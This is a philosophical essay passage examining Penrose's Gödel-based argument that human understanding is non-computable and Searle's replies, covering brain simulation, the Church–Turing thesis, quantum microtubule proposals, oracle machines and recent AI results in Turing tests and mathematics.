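If mathematicians reliably use their brains to do something that no algorithm could do, it is reasonable to conclude that no algorithm could fully simulate those brains. Searle attacks this inference by distinguishing between following an algorithm and being something that an algorithm can model. The inference also depends on what actual mathematicians do, but Penrose's replies about errors concern what ideal mathematicians could do in principle, and a brain that only approximates that ideal might be computable.

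The conclusion about awareness is harder to defend. McDermott complains that Penrose treats consciousness as a single attribute that accounts for insight, awareness and free will, and asks what this implies about five-year-old children. Butterfield points out that "consciousness" may be an umbrella term for several independent things. A being could then have mathematical thoughts without experiences such as pain, and presumably the reverse. A proof that mathematical insight is not computable would therefore leave open whether a computer could taste a strawberry or understand a story about a burned hamburger. Penrose needs a reason beyond the theorem to think that the same physical process is responsible for mathematical insight, experience and understanding.

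### What computers should be unable to do

Unlike Searle, Penrose expects a lack of understanding to show in behaviour. In 1990 he wrote that computation could never properly simulate even the "outward manifestations" of consciousness. In 1996 he added that, at least in most cases, sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a computer that had no genuine understanding.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin had objected that everything a person says in a lifetime is finite, so some program could produce all of it. Penrose replied that, by the same reasoning, we could learn nothing about physics from observation, since astronomers' data are finite too. He also pointed out that a table of stored answers to every possible conversation would be exponentially larger than anything human memory has to hold, and that whoever filled it with correct mathematical answers would need understanding.

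These replies work against stored answers, but recent language models do not use such a table. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported a Turing test in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the questioners chose it as the human 73% of the time. Turing had suggested that a computer might succeed 30% of the time in a five-minute test by 2000. But Penrose's 1990 guess was about a *proper* pass, which he said would require extensive to-and-fro probing. Five minutes hardly allows that, so the result casts doubt on his guess without clearly refuting it.

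Evidence from mathematics bears more directly on Penrose's argument. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that further computer checks confirmed it. Logicians have long known that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a particular computation never stops, so a computer helped to establish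 the kind of truth that Penrose's argument is about.

This does not contradict the theorem. Under the theorem, every sound procedure misses some computation that never stops, but not necessarily this one. Because the proof can be written in Lean, a blind search through all possible Lean proofs would have found it eventually, but not in any realistic amount of time, so the achievement was finding it without such a search.

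Penrose's informal case is weakened more, since it appeals largely to the idea that finding a hard proof takes an insight that computers lack. Feferman, who was unconvinced by the Gödel argument, described mathematical discovery as a marvellous combination of heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and agreed with Penrose that it requires an understanding that machines cannot share. Penrose could say that the understanding came from Alpöge, who guided the approach, or from the mathematicians whose writing Claude learned from. But in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and nobody could have supplied Claude with a proof that did not yet exist. Either computers can have this kind of insight, or mathematical discovery needs less of it than Penrose and Feferman thought.

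No number of successes, by computers or by humans, could prove whether everything mathematicians do is computable. Penrose told Maudlin that the reasonable approach is to judge a theory by how well it explains what people observe. By that standard, the case for a non-computable ingredient in mathematical thought is weaker now than when Penrose made it.

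## Searle against Penrose: simulating the brain and explaining understanding

Searle agreed with Penrose that the computer is a poor model of the mind, but he thought Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem failed. In his view, a computer could still simulate everything that goes on in a mathematician's brain. They also disagreed about what would explain understanding, and each complained that the other had explained very little.

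### Following an algorithm and fitting one

In his 1995 review of *Shadows of the Mind* for The New York Review of Books, Searle asks what computational models of the mind are for. Penrose writes as if people and computers were competing to establish mathematical truths. Some early researchers wanted programs that could prove theorems, but Searle says that most later ones wanted to model what happens inside people, at a level between conscious thought and the firing of neurons. Someone who models vision this way cares as much about optical illusions as about accurate sight.

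Searle says that whenever a mathematician gets an answer right or wrong, some possible simulation models what she did. He argues that simulating her has no more to do with finding mathematical truths than simulating Brazil's economy has to do with getting rich in Brazil. He concludes that Penrose confuses the algorithms that mathematicians follow with algorithms that describe what their brains do. Even if mathematicians follow no theorem-proving algorithm, an algorithm might still describe what their brains do.

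Searle's wording is too weak, though. If each answer can have its own simulation, a program that just prints the answer would be enough, and such programs obviously exist. He needs a single program that reproduces what the mathematician would say to any question. His distinction between following and describing still applies to that program, but he hasn't shown that it exists.

Searle also objected to the word "knowable". The proof assumes that procedure *A* is sound, and this assumption can't be part of *A*. Adding it produces a larger procedure, which needs its own soundness assumption, and so on without end. Penrose could accept this, since he thinks understanding goes beyond every fixed set of rules. But Searle is right that Penrose leaves it unclear what people can know about soundness.

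### Penrose's reply about levels

Penrose (1996) replied in a footnote that Searle had not properly grasped non-computability or its effect on what people do. If no algorithm could produce what mathematicians say, any computer model of them will get some of their behaviour wrong, whatever the model's purpose.

According to Freeman's review in Times Higher Education, Searle had accused Penrose of moving illegitimately between levels of description. The same brain can be described as atoms, a network of neurons or a person proving a theorem. Penrose replied in his 2002 chapter that computability is an absolute mathematical notion and does not depend on the level, so "Searle's argument is simply wrong".

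The chapter also rejects Searle's view that, at a trivial level, "everything is a digital computer". Searle held that nothing is a computer because of its physics alone. He argued that electrical pulses are symbols only because people treat them as symbols, and that people could treat almost anything that way. For example, if an open window counts as 1 and a closed window as 0, the window is a very simple computer. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he said the same of molecules, solar systems and beer cans, since one can describe each as carrying out a computer program. Penrose thought that philosophers had got this idea from computer people, whom the physicists had misled.

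Penrose's toy universe, which turns red or blue each second, is a counterexample to the idea that everything carries out a program, at least trivially. Anyone can write 1 for each red second and 0 for each blue one, just as Searle did with the window, but no Turing machine can produce the whole list of 1s and 0s. Searle may be right that the labels depend on people, but labelling a thing's states with symbols doesn't make its behaviour computable.

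Searle in turn accused Penrose of treating neurons as little computers just because their behaviour is computable. The path of a baseball is computable too, he wrote, but that does not make baseballs "baseball computers". This is true, but it does little to weaken Penrose's argument, which depends only on whether a computer could simulate neurons.

### A simulated mathematician

Suppose a computer simulates a mathematician neuron by neuron. She knows that some procedure *A* is sound, works through the four-step proof and says, "*C*ₖ(*k*) never stops." The program uses the signals that reach each neuron to calculate what it does, passes the results to other neurons, and translates the signals sent to her throat and tongue into words.

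If the firing of neurons is computable, and so is its translation into words, then the words are computable too, because a computer can do one calculation after the other. This holds even though the firing of a neuron and the statement of a theorem belong to different levels of description. If Penrose could prove that no algorithm produces what mathematicians say, he would also have proved that something in the process behind their words is not computable. He is right that Searle can't avoid this conclusion by switching to another level of description.

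But Penrose has not proved that no algorithm produces what mathematicians say. His theorem rules out only an algorithm that people could know to be sound, and the simulation can work without anyone knowing that it is sound. It would copy the mathematician's errors, and, as Chalmers argued, a system as complex as a brain may be too complicated to check.

The same proof applies to the simulation. A procedure *B* could ask the simulated mathematician whether a given computation runs forever, give her as long as she likes, and stop if she says it does. By the same steps as before, there is a number *j* for which *B*(*j*, *j*) and *C*ⱼ(*j*) are the same computation. If she says *C*ⱼ(*j*) never stops, *B*(*j*, *j*) stops, so *C*ⱼ(*j*) stops too, and she is wrong. If she never makes such mistakes, *C*ⱼ(*j*) runs forever, but she will never say so. She can go beyond any procedure she knows to be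 sound, but *B* is built from her own judgement, and she may have no way to know that her judgement is sound.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar point with the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Penrose called this way of putting his argument a "travesty", because he was writing about the understanding that mathematicians share, not one person's private algorithm. But the computer could simulate the whole mathematical community with the same result.

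Penrose also maintained that mathematicians are "really doing what they think they are doing", rather than blindly following an unfathomable algorithm. Searle's distinction is a good answer. A computer can use Newton's equations to predict where the planets will be, even though the planets move without calculating anything. Likewise, a program too complicated for anyone to understand might correctly predict every step of a mathematician's proof, while she reasons through it exactly as it seems to her.

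### What the Church–Turing thesis leaves open

The example assumes that neurons are computable, and Searle had a bad reason for believing this. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argued that it follows "trivially" from Church's thesis that a computer can simulate the brain. He took the thesis to mean that a digital computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. On this view, a computer can simulate the brain just as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market.

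In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, Copeland objects that Searle has misstated the thesis, and finds the same inference in Searle's 1997 book *The Mystery of Consciousness*. The thesis covers only what a person with paper and pencil could calculate, given unlimited time and patience, by following a finite number of exact instructions that require no insight. A Turing machine can calculate anything that such a person could. Turing's own version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, likewise covers only work that follows a rule of thumb or is "purely mechanical".

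This doesn't limit what a brain can do, or what a machine could do using a process that no clerk could imitate. Copeland calls the mistake the Church–Turing fallacy and says it is common among philosophers. Pigliucci (2013) makes the same criticism of computational theories of mind, which assume that psychological processes are computable. *The Church-Turing Fallacy* uses the name for a slightly different mistake, that of thinking the thesis shows that the mind has a computational explanation. Searle never thought that, but he did make the mistake about simulation.

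Without this argument, Searle has to rely on evidence about real brains. That evidence may be enough, since even Penrose expects ordinary classical physics to be computable and looks for an exception only where quantum effects are involved. But relying on it makes weak AI a scientific hypothesis that could be false, rather than something that follows from logic.

The evidence for Penrose's view is incomplete too. Doyle (1990), in *Roger Penrose's The Emperor's New Mind*, accepted that the physics of the brain might not be computable, but pointed out that mental processes could still be. He compared the brain to a machine built from flip-flops, small circuits that each store a 0 or a 1. The machine's digital calculations are computable even though the equations that describe a flip-flop probably are not. So Penrose would need to find non-computable physics in the brain and also show that it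 affects what people think.

### What gives brains understanding

In his 1990 summary, Penrose called Searle's position "tenable" but "not a very helpful one". Searle says that brains have minds and that electronic computers don't have them just by running programs, but Penrose wanted to know why. He later added that scientists concentrate on what they can observe from outside. If a machine simulated all the outward effects of consciousness, a scientist would suspect it was conscious. Searle accepts weak AI but rejects strong AI, and anyone who thinks like this scientist will find it hard to do the same. Penrose avoids the difficulty by rejecting both weak and strong AI.

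Searle answers that brains have the right causal powers. He holds that certain processes in the brain cause consciousness, so anything else that causes it must have powers at least equal to the brain's. In his 1990 letter, he compares this to an airplane, which needs a bird's ability to overcome gravity but not its feathers. He argues that a program can't supply such powers because it is only a pattern of symbols, and any effects come from the material that carries it out. As an example, he imagines a computer built from beer cans, with ping-pong balls hitting the cans in the same pattern as a brain chemical acts on its receptors when someone takes cocaine. He says no neurobiologist would seriously believe that the cans feel high.

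Searle is probably right about the beer cans, but this doesn't show which powers matter. He admitted that his principle was a tautology and that the relevant brain processes were still largely unknown. Maynard Smith, replying to the letter, asked what consciousness depends on if it depends neither on what the units are made of nor on how they are arranged. Engineers know how a wing produces lift, so they can check whether a new design will fly. Penrose's complaint is fair because Searle has no comparable theory of understanding, and we can't use his principle to determine whether a silicon chip has the necessary powers.

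### Penrose's quantum proposal

Penrose at least suggests where to look. In quantum theory, a particle can be in several states at once, such as being in two different places. When someone measures it, they find only one of these states, and in the standard theory chance determines which. Penrose believes that the theory is incomplete and that a non-computable process, not chance, determines the outcome. He connects this process with gravity. He and Stuart Hameroff proposed that it takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. It would act across many neurons at once and change the strength of the connections between them.

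Searle replied that other quantum theories of consciousness replace one mystery with two, and that Penrose adds a third, a non-computable quantum mechanics that nobody has discovered. "How is it supposed to work?" he asked. Penrose thinks that physics needs a new theory of measurement, whatever the truth about minds. He admits that most physicists seem to disagree, and the proposals closest to his own rely entirely on chance. He gives reasons to expect that the new theory will be non-computable but calls them "far from conclusive", so for now that claim depends mainly on the Gödel argument.

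Searle also accused Penrose of a fallacy. He argued that even if no computer could simulate consciousness, one might still simulate whatever causes it, so exotic physics would be unnecessary. The objection is reasonable if "consciousness" means how an experience feels, since a feeling is not an answer that anyone could compute. But Penrose argues from what mathematicians say, and a computer that could simulate the causes of a mathematician's words could also compute the words. Searle could avoid this only if the mathematician's consciousness made her neurons do something they would not otherwise have done. Maynard Smith doubted that Searle could say this, because Searle also holds that the neurons cause the consciousness.

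Penrose faces a version of the question he put to Searle, because liver cells also contain microtubules, yet livers are not conscious. He replied that microtubules in neurons lie parallel to one another and are mostly stable, whereas in most other cells they spread out from a centre and keep growing and shrinking. This difference may be relevant, but he doesn't explain how it would produce understanding, and he says that the right physics would not be enough to solve the mystery. Mabaquiao, in *Searle's and Penrose's Noncomputational Frameworks for Naturalizing the Mind*, concludes that both men fail to give a scientific account of the mind, mainly because they do not resolve conflicts such as the one between subjective experience and objective science.

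### Oracle machines in the Chinese room

Even if Penrose is right that something in the brain is not computable, this would not obviously explain why people, unlike computers, understand Chinese. One could test this explanation by considering a machine that does more than compute.

Turing imagined such a machine in his doctoral thesis of 1938. An oracle machine follows a formal program, but it has one or more basic operations that no Turing machine can perform. For example, one operation might determine whether any given Turing machine ever halts. The oracle machine writes the case on its tape and enters a special state that calls the oracle. The oracle then puts the machine into one of two states, one for yes and one for no, and the program continues. Turing did not say how an oracle would work, and nobody has built one.

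Copeland points out that an oracle machine's program is just as formal as an ordinary computer's, but the person in the Chinese room could not carry it out. The person has only paper, a pencil and instructions, and no instructions that a person could follow would do the oracle's job. Searle's argument requires the person to do everything that the machine does and still not understand Chinese. So even if the argument succeeds against ordinary programs, it doesn't rule out a formal program being enough for a mind.

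Searle might put the oracle in the room as a sealed box. The man writes two numbers on a card and pushes it through a slot, and a lamp signals yes or no. He still wouldn't learn any Chinese. But the box does part of the work, and a critic could say that the man and the box together understand. Searle answered a similar objection by offering to memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. He can't memorize the box, because it can answer infinitely many questions and no rule he could learn would produce all the answers.

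The box doesn't help Penrose much either. Its lamp only answers questions about Turing machines, and it is hard to see how those answers would give meaning to Chinese symbols if the program's other steps did not. A machine could do things no computer can and still, for all anyone knows, understand nothing about a burned hamburger. Non-computability may be necessary for understanding, as Penrose believes, but it does not supply meaning by itself.

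Penrose does not think that oracle machines would capture human understanding. In *Shadows of the Mind*, he extended the Gödel argument to them. The proof relies on a numbered list of programs, and the programs of oracle machines can be listed in the same way. A knowably sound procedure that uses the oracle will therefore fail to identify some oracle machine that never halts. A stronger oracle could settle those cases, but the proof also applies to machines that use it, and so on up the levels. This suggested to Penrose that the physics of the brain must go beyond every level, a conclusion he found "rather alarming". He added that he wouldn't blame readers who lost faith in his argument at this point.

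Penrose hinted at a way around the problem, which is that human understanding might differ from every oracle machine without being more powerful than all of them. Copeland tries to make sense of this with a class of problems that are too hard for any Turing machine but easier than the halting problem. Perhaps human understanding can solve exactly those problems. But one can imagine an oracle for them too, and the Gödel argument applies to the machines that use it.

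The argument therefore applies to any procedure that people could know to be sound, not only to computer programs, as long as they can put procedures of that type in a numbered list and describe the steps of the proof in the same terms. If physicists discovered the non-computable laws that Penrose is looking for, they might be able to list the procedures that those laws make possible. The Gödel argument would then apply to those procedures too, and Penrose would have to conclude that mathematicians use none of the ones that people could know to be sound.
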